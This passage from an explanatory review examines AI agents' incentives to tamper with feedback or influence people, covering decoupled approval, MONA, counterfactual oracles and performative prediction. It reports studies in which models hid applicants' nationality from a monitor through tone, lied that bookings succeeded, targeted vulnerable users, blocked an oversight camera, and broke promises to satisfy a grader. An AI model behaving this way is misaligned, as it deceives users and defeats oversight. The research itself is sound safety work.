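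Being unriggable isn't enough to prevent this kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the program reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

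They also put the parents in a gridworld where money was worth 10 points to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor, and each step took away 0.1 points. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the counterfactual learner went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary learner first walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner did not ask either of them. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's, so it went for the money. It valued this plan at 4.9 but scored −0.1 by the mother's standard. When all combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary learner asked the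 father because he was closer. It valued that plan at 5.2 but actually scored 2.45, while the counterfactual learner walked to the mother and scored 5.0.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle much of it in advance, which leaves less room to correct mistakes. They must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for the agent, so the method, like Turner's scheme, needs somebody to identify the people first.

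### Marking actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents decoupled approval, a method that separates the action an agent takes from the action it asks a supervisor to rate. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and learns only from the supervisor's rating of the other.

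Suppose the inspector rates painting at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever mark the robot receives next. A robot that receives marks for what it has just done gets 10 for pressing and 1 for painting, so it learns to press. A decoupled robot instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button 20% of the time, its marks rise by 2 on average, whichever action it asked about. Painting then averages 3 and pressing averages 2, so painting still leads by 1 point, as it would if the button had no effect.

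Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when tampering raises or lowers every mark equally. They think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions improve only their own marks. Suppose pressing the button instead convinces the inspector that pressing it deserves a 10, while painting stays at 1. If the robot presses 20% of the time, the marks for pressing average 2, which is higher than painting's. If it presses 5% of the time, they average 0.5, which is lower. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough. Flattery that puts an inspector in a generous mood resembles the original button, while a persuasive argument for streaky paint resembles the one that improves only its own marks.

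The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with that feedback by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
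| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbed the blocks when it had nothing to gain by it. The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval of single actions, and decoupling removed much of the remaining disturbance. But the approval was unusually good because it came from a network that had already learned the task from rewards nobody could alter, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

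### Approval of steps, not of results

*MONA* also relies on an overseer's approval of each step, but it does not use decoupling. It gives an action no credit for later rewards, including any that depend on what people do afterwards.

In one MONA experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for valid tests, and then for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them but failed better tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

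In another task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, accuracy fell sharply for the ordinary model but not for the MONA model.

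In the remaining task, a gridworld, a camera is meant to end the episode once the agent has pushed one box into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, but the fully short-sighted agent did not.

A short-sighted agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to discover such a move. The loss in performance varied between tasks. In the loan task, MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, so it gave up only the gain from cheating. In the gridworld, when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed to plan further ahead to perform well. In 2025, the researchers judged MONA unnecessary for the systems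 of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

The overseer must also decide on approval without looking at results. In a variant of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent then learned to influence the copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Similarly, a manager who approved a salesperson's pitch only after seeing whether customers bought would reward whatever made them buy.

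### What language models learn from users and graders

MONA offers no protection against a single reply that pleases the person who rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this problem by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose earlier safety training had left it mostly well behaved, and trained it in four settings:

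- Users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks.
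- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the first setting with a mix of users, only some of whom did. Even when those users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

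Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers then tried having another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but the result for the 2% suggests that a model could learn it from only a few.

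Users who rated the assistant after reaching the airport would soon expose a false booking. *MONA* discusses a similar proposal by Liang and colleagues, in which raters see a simulation of an answer's consequences. This could reduce flattery, but it also makes the rating depend on outcomes, which is what brought the cheating back in the loan task.

Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery (sycophancy) in existing models comes from feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in people's ratings lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in preference data collected by Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But Perez and colleagues had found sycophancy in models never trained on preferences, although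 this result didn't replicate on OpenAI's models. In November 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed models with fully public training data through every saved stage and traced most of their sycophancy to earlier training on general text and example answers.

Both accounts can be right. Williams and colleagues showed that feedback alone can turn a mostly harmless model into a manipulative one, but ordinary flattery may still have another source. If much of it comes from imitating text, a model could keep flattering its users even after its designers removed every incentive to do so.

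Another question is whether models learn to track the judge itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The behavior a grader rewards is usually the behavior developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and company leaders who insisted on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

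| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty depended much more on the grader than the early version's did. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify reports and in tests of harmless coding style choices. In one of the style tests, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the grader's influence rose from 2 to 15 points.

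The grader in these documents was a program, and the models followed its supposed preferences without trying to change them, so the experiments don't show feedback tampering or manipulation of people. They do suggest that training can produce a motive for both, because a model that acts to satisfy its judge would benefit if the judge were easier to satisfy.

### Would the agent still ask, explain or warn?

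Removing an agent's motive to influence people's feedback may also remove some good behaviour. People want an assistant to ask when an instruction is unclear, explain its choices and point out its own mistakes, and all of these influence their feedback. The ways of removing the motive differ in how much reason they leave the agent to ask about unclear instructions.

| Remedy | Link it cuts | Does the agent have a reason to ask? |
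|---|---|---|
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | Later reward function to present score | No |
| Direct learning | Feedback to reward | Yes, if the answer would be informative |
| Counterfactual reward | Real actions to the feedback that sets the reward | Only to learn what people would have said under the safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Action taken to the mark that judges it | Only if the supervisor approves of asking |
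| MONA | Action to later rewards | Only if the overseer approves of asking |

The objection holds against an agent that optimizes its present reward function. The agent gathered the diamond only because the user stood in its way, and would have gathered rocks if the user had been in a far corner. These designs are all ways of choosing which causal paths count towards the score, as path-specific objectives are in general, and an agent has no reason to use a path that doesn't count.

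A direct learner has the opposite fault. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to find out more. But it also has a reason to improve the feedback it receives. If the robot were a direct learner and noticed that a yellow lamp was hiding streaks from the inspector, it would mention the lamp to make later marks more informative, even though its marks would fall.

An agent with an incentive to influence feedback won't necessarily ask for it, either. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld, one learner avoided consulting its parents because their answer would have given it a goal that earned less reward.

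Many warnings don't depend on feedback. A robot whose reward already includes its owner's health has a reason to warn the owner about poisonous fumes, whatever that does to its marks. The hard case is a confession whose main effect is to lower the agent's own marks. Suppose the inspector rates mentioning the lamp at 2 and keeping quiet at 1, but mentioning it lowers the next mark by 3, whatever that mark is for. A robot that receives marks for what it has just done gets −1 for speaking and 1 for silence, so it learns to keep quiet. Under decoupled approval, the drop affects the marks for speaking and for silence equally, so speaking keeps its lead of 1 point. Decoupled approval removes the gain from tampering in the same way.

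This works only if the supervisor can see that speaking is worthwhile. An inspector who has never noticed the lamp may rate the remark as a waste of time. *MONA* allows the agent to explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warns that this can also help the agent win approval for a bad step.

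## What should an agent count when people act on its output?

The painting robot's work had many effects besides the inspector's mark, but an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, affects the world almost entirely through its readers. If it forecasts a storm and nobody reads the forecast, the boats go out as usual. An impact penalty that counts readers' reactions would therefore rule out nearly every useful answer. Exempting those reactions would let almost any answer through.

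### Letting one effect through

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for ways to let a wanted effect past the penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. (To make that world possible, they send the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing.)

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that lowering the penalty's weight would be enough. The mere news that the AI had acted might spread and affect economic policy or later AI research, so there may be no weight at which the AI acts and still has a low impact.

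They therefore exempt the AI's message, O. A backup device sends a random message if the AI doesn't come on, so the same words could, by extraordinary luck, have gone out without the AI. The penalty becomes

R = max_w | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |

In Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, X means that the AI was turned on and ¬X that it wasn't. V_w describes a possible world w by a huge number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest gap between the probability of V_w given X and its probability given ¬X, when the same message is sent in both cases. Readers see the same words either way, so their reactions don't add to the penalty. Anything else the AI does, such as copying itself onto another computer, is still covered. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message itself can still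 be very dangerous.

They also describe a narrower exemption, which covers the success of the advice but not the message that conveys it. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a device picks one at random if the AI is off. If the chosen share beats all the others, the owner announces that the advice was good. The penalty then compares a world in which the AI picked the winner with one in which the device did, though the device had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The AI acts as a "probability pump", raising the probability of a result that the owner might have reached by luck. The designers must use the announcement only for this comparison, because an AI with the goal of producing the announcement could do so without giving any good advice.

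The two exemptions treat persuasion differently, provided that the device in the second one sends nothing but the name of a share.

| What the AI does | Message exempt | Success exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Names a good share, and the owner gets rich | Not counted | Not counted |
| Adds a plea that talks the owner into giving it a bank account | Not counted | Counted |
| Breaks into the exchange to push the share up | Counted | Counted, except for the share's success |

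When the message is exempt, the agent is not penalized for the plea, because the same plea from a random device would have worked just as well and the two effects cancel. Turner's later scheme allowed scapegoating through a similar cancellation.

In another design, two AIs, Alice and Bob, help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so Alice can send the correct coordinate and still have a low impact. She can also count people's reactions in full, since a missed shot leaves them little to react to. The design fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

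### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Exempting the message from the assessment does not protect against an oracle that can gain reward by influencing its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. The paper's counterfactual oracle is designed to have no incentive to give that answer.

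Occasionally, with a small probability, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity that people asked about, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports what it really expects. An example is the squared error with a minus sign. The best answer is then

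o = E(F | E)

which is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Clever wording gains nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader to influence.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two linked worlds, the real one and one in which nobody reads the answer. No causal path runs from the real world to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned its base profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, which is correct if the forecast stays hidden. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published forecast for this company would be correct only if it were 10.5. In training, the network's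 error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

The design has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1% of answers are hidden, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. The automatic judge also has to be able to find out the true answer. If people ask whether a treatment will work, for example, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which everyone had read the second one's answer. A missing answer can itself affect what people do. If depositors expect a daily figure on their bank's health and none appears one morning, they may fear the worst, and an oracle predicting the world in which its answer goes unread would have to predict that fear.

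*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's planning model, so no real answer has to go unread. The oracle then depends on that model to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

The same paper notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a flood will kill ten people, and the residents leave in time. An oracle scored on what really happened would lose points because its warning worked. A counterfactual oracle would not, because its score depends only on what happens when nobody hears the warning.

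### A forecast that helps cause a bank run

In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Suppose that a published forecast q makes the chance of a run

p = 0.2 + 0.6q

Without a forecast, the chance is 0.2, which is also what a counterfactual oracle would answer. Publishing that figure frightens some depositors and raises the chance to 0.32, which makes the forecast wrong. A published forecast stays right only if p equals q, which gives 0.4q = 0.2, so q = 0.5.

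The self-consistent forecast is accurate, but it makes a run much more likely than the inaccurate one does. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy wouldn't choose it either. A forecast's average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

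The only truthful forecast has the worst score. Announcing that a run is impossible or certain scores better, because either announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. Those two forecasts tie here, but if the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.21, the error would be 0.19 for announcing that a run is certain and 0.21 for ruling one out. The forecaster would then get the best score by starting a panic. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecast can't change the outcome.

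Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in a 2020 paper. They call a forecast performatively stable if it best fits the data it helps to produce, and performatively optimal if it has the best score after accounting for its own influence. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

A forecaster can reach the stable point without any wish to influence people. Suppose an analyst publishes 0.2, finds that runs occur 32% of the time at banks with that forecast, and corrects the figure to 0.32. Further corrections give 0.392, then 0.435, and the forecasts approach 0.5. Each correction is meant only to fit the evidence, but it also makes a run more likely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of repeated retraining converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the forecast and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

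Designers could try changing the scoring rule instead. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as designers like to a self-consistent one, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In the bank example, a rule that succeeded would lead the agent to publish 0.5.

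A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to start or calm a panic, but publishing its answer of 0.2 still raises the chance of a run by 12 percentage points. The oracle's score doesn't include that increase, so whoever decides whether to publish must count it. A regulator could read the figure privately and strengthen the bank before anyone else saw it.

Advice is harder to handle this way than forecasting, because an oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer can't predict how well people will do by following it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. It can take people's actions into account because its reward depends on what happens after they act. To judge its choice of research project, for example, people could fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle based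 on the difference in results. But an oracle choosing from a list of shares could pick one that will rise only because investors hear the recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise asking questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

### Does a reader's choice end the agent's responsibility?

The extra 12 points come from depositors choosing to withdraw their money. Courts sometimes treat another person's choice as breaking the chain of causation. In a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed choice normally does break it. For example, a weather forecaster does not cause a burglary when a burglar reads the forecast and picks a foggy night.

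The rule has several exceptions. A waiter who unknowingly serves poisoned soup isn't acting on full information, so the poisoner remains the cause of the death. Hart and Honoré also don't regard people as acting freely when they are under threat or acting reasonably to protect their lives or property. They treat persuasion as a separate kind of connection, in which a person who gives someone else a reason to do harm may have to answer for that harm even though the other person chose to do it.

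People usually aren't responsible for what someone else does just because they foresaw it. A shop that sells kitchen knives, for example, can foresee that a customer will eventually misuse one. This changes when a person had a duty to guard against exactly what happened. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for a theft from a customer's house because the decorator had left the front door unlocked while out getting wallpaper.

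Depositors who read the 0.2 forecast and withdraw their savings act knowingly, but they are protecting their property. On Hart and Honoré's account, their choice therefore does not clearly break the causal chain between the forecast and the run. A speculator who read the same forecast and spread a rumour that the bank had already closed would break that chain. If the forecaster had published a false figure of 0.9, the depositors would have acted on bad information.

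A designer could build this rule into an impact penalty by exempting only harm that results from a person's free and informed act. Unlike a blanket exemption for people's actions, this would give the agent a reason to keep its readers informed. But the agent could still avoid the penalty by acting through people who are willing to do wrong. For example, if it needed a door broken down, it could truthfully tell a burglar what was behind it, and the damage would be exempt because the burglar chose freely and knew the facts.

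Ordinary people seem less willing to excuse influencers. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 50 participants, who read about outcomes with five contributors and rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 10. Because they rated only contributors, an influencer and a follower had each cast one vote for the winning side.

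In one experiment, some club members could see another member's vote before casting their own. In another, mentors advised other members how to vote. The remaining experiment replaced people with gears in a toy that worked if at least three of its five gears turned.

| Setting | Could influence others | Open to influence | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 8.34 if aware of it, 7.90 if not | 8.17 | 7.57 |
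| Mentors' advice | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |
| Gears | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |

Mentors received higher ratings when more people followed their advice, from 7.86 when nobody did to 8.47 when everyone did. When votes were visible, the number of followers made no clear difference. Some participants thought that seeing another vote gave a member more power, which may explain why members who saw one also received high ratings.

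The comparison between gears and mentors is the most interesting one for an agent deciding how to treat human responses. After adjustment for the number of contributors, a gear that could turn others scored 1.22 points more than the gears it could turn, and a mentor scored 1.15 points more than a mentee. These results give no sign that participants held an influencer less responsible because the influence passed through somebody's choice. But different people rated the gears and the mentors, so this isn't a direct test.

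The mentees' ratings also stayed above 7. Participants could hold one person more responsible without holding another less responsible, whereas a Shapley calculation divides a fixed total.

When Hu and colleagues reanalysed the data and allowed the effects to vary between participants, influencers still scored higher than independent contributors in every experiment. The difference between aware and unaware voters was no longer reliable, and neither was the ranking of influenced and independent contributors. The outcomes were mild, such as a club proposal passing or failing, and none of the influencers was an AI. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people would judge an AI whose reader then did serious harm.

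### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes a distinction close to Hart and Honoré's. It treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through a third party's free action. Claude must also meet a higher standard when it acts unasked than when it follows an instruction.

In this document, a harm counts for less when it comes about through someone else's free choice, but it still counts. Anthropic also has Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and look for the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough for Claude to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Each sender chooses freely, but Claude considers how often senders as a group would misuse the answer, much as an insurer estimates how often burglaries happen.

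OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the new version, in which minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The summary doesn't mention giving less weight to consequences that come about through other people's actions. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a model sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media might then amplify. OpenAI listed this harm among the model's own errors, even though it grows through other people's decisions to share.

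*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. The instruction to control and communicate side effects was a root-level rule, which users can't override, and is now a user-level rule, which they can. Under a new root-level rule, the model must treat its side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this rule doesn't mention direct effects. The omission could matter for a model that writes for readers, because their reaction is often the purpose of the writing and not a side effect. The new version also forbids the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

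Suppose an AI assistant at a financial newsletter calculates that a bank has a 20% chance of a run, and that publishing that estimate would raise the chance to 32%. The editor asks it to draft an article giving the 20% figure.

Under Anthropic's rules, the withdrawals count for less than if the assistant had moved the deposits itself, because readers decide whether to withdraw. The instruction also lowers the standard the assistant has to meet. The assistant would probably write the article, particularly since depositors have an interest in knowing the risk. OpenAI's rules would probably lead to the same article for different reasons. The withdrawals are foreseeable, so the assistant should take them into account and tell the editor about the likely rise to 32%. But OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, which is a reason to leave the decision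 to the editor.

Suppose the editor has bet against the bank and asks for an article putting the chance at 90%. By the formula above, publishing it would raise the true chance to 74%. The assistant should refuse under both documents. The article would be a lie, and readers' choices would no longer be informed, so Anthropic's discount for a third party's free action would have little justification.

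In a third version, the editor forbids publication before Monday, but the assistant thinks depositors should know at once. It could email the figure to a journalist, who would freely decide whether to print it. OpenAI's rule against indirect action forbids this regardless of the journalist's freedom to decide. Under Anthropic's rules, the journalist's choice would count in the assistant's favour, but acting unasked and against an instruction would count against it.

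These cases have fairly clear answers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document do too, so they do little to show what the model should do when the considerations really conflict. A harder case would be a true article that helped a few thousand readers save their money but ruined the depositors who didn't read it. Anthropic doesn't state the size of its discount, so the discount doesn't determine how much of the added 12 points the assistant should count. Under OpenAI's rules, the editor can waive the instruction to control side effects, but the depositors who would bear those effects aren't users and have no say.

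## How could an agent recognise that something in its world is responding?

Most of the methods described so far, including Turner's scheme, start from the designers' list of people. A robot painting cars in an unfamiliar town would have to work out for itself that the neighbour shouting from a window is responding to it and that the drying paint is not. Researchers have proposed formal tests that might help, but these are designed to detect agents, meaning anything that pursues a goal, rather than people specifically.

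### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two main ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what you know about how it is made. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly. Nobody could predict an owner's telephone call from the state of the owner's brain cells, but the call is easy to predict if you know that the owner wants the old colour back. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for understanding AI agents too, since when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

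*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the stances into a calculation. It begins with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics gives a better explanation. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a mechanism or as something with a goal. The network that picks AlphaGo's moves takes an enormous list of numbers to describe as a mechanism, but only a few words to describe as wanting to win at Go.

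Their formula starts from even odds and compares how well the two kinds of description predict a system's behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, each following a fixed rule that maps situations to actions. M_g is the same probability averaged over many possible goals, assuming that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake.

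Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They described the triangle both as a device that could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, and as an agent that wanted to reach a balloon. The table gives the surprise under each description, which is the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability. Each extra unit means the behaviour was about 2.7 times less likely under that description.

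| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
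| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

The triangle that changed course is classified as an agent only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its surprise under the agent description rises to 92.1, and the device description fits better. A painting robot would need the same allowance to recognise an owner as an agent if the owner set off to complain and then decided to go to lunch.

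Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, a system that can only go left or right has so few possible behaviours that a description of its goal is no shorter than a description of what it does. Second, the calculation uses only what a system actually did, so luck can be mistaken for purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what something trying to stop the water would do.

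### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton and colleagues propose a different test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

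Their worked example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

It can reach the cheese by moving right when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Changing the chance of slipping or the chance that the cheese is on the right can change its best choice.

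| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that has learned about the change will switch from right to left in both of the altered worlds.

Kenton and colleagues formalise this by giving every ordinary variable in a causal model a partner called a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Here, the mouse's choice is paired with its decision rule, its position with the odds of slipping, and whether it gets the cheese with the odds for the cheese. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing the odds for every trial changes a mechanism variable, and the mouse can learn about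 the change from experience.

An experimenter can then vary one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and watch whether the mouse's decision rule changes. It does so for both the ice and the cheese. Two further experiments reveal which variable is a decision and which is a goal:

- To check that the choice is a decision, the experimenter disconnects it from its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse then stops adapting to the odds, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.
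- To check whether something is a goal, the experimenter disconnects it from everything further along the causal path. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese, and the mouse still adapts to the odds for that, so the cheese is the goal.

The first of these experiments rules out changes that only look like adaptation. Suppose engineers fit a new boiler that shakes, and the shaking opens a loose valve in its supply pipe. The valve's behaviour has changed along with the boiler's, but the valve would have opened even if no water ran through it.

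Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way. People often fail to do this. For example, an owner might keep ringing a complaints line for weeks after the firm had stopped answering it.

### Which things respond?

The table applies the test to six cases. Kenton and colleagues discuss four of them (people, thermostats, trained policies and firms), and the same reasoning extends to the other two.

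| Case | Would it adapt by itself? | Would it adapt together with whatever made it? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner deciding whether to complain | Yes, once informed | Yes |
| A driver flinching at a pink lorry | No | Yes, if natural selection counts as a maker |
| A thermostat | No | Yes |
| A trained policy that has stopped learning | Usually not | Yes |
| A company setting a price | Yes, once informed | Yes |
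| An AI assistant acting for a customer | Yes, if it can take in the change | Yes |

People are the easiest case because one can tell them what has changed. If the painting firm announced that it would ignore telephone complaints but answer letters, owners would write letters. But the test applies to one variable at a time rather than to a whole person. Although the driver is an agent, the flinch is not a decision, because the driver would still flinch if flinching led to something else. The same is largely true of the gasp in Yudkowsky's example. An owner who gasps at a pink car usually does so regardless of what the gasp leads to, so a penalty that exempted only adaptive responses would still count the gasp.

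If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about such heaters would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore class the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a policy trained by trial and error usually won't adapt once learning stops, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Language models complicate this because many can adapt to a change described to them even though their weights stay fixed.

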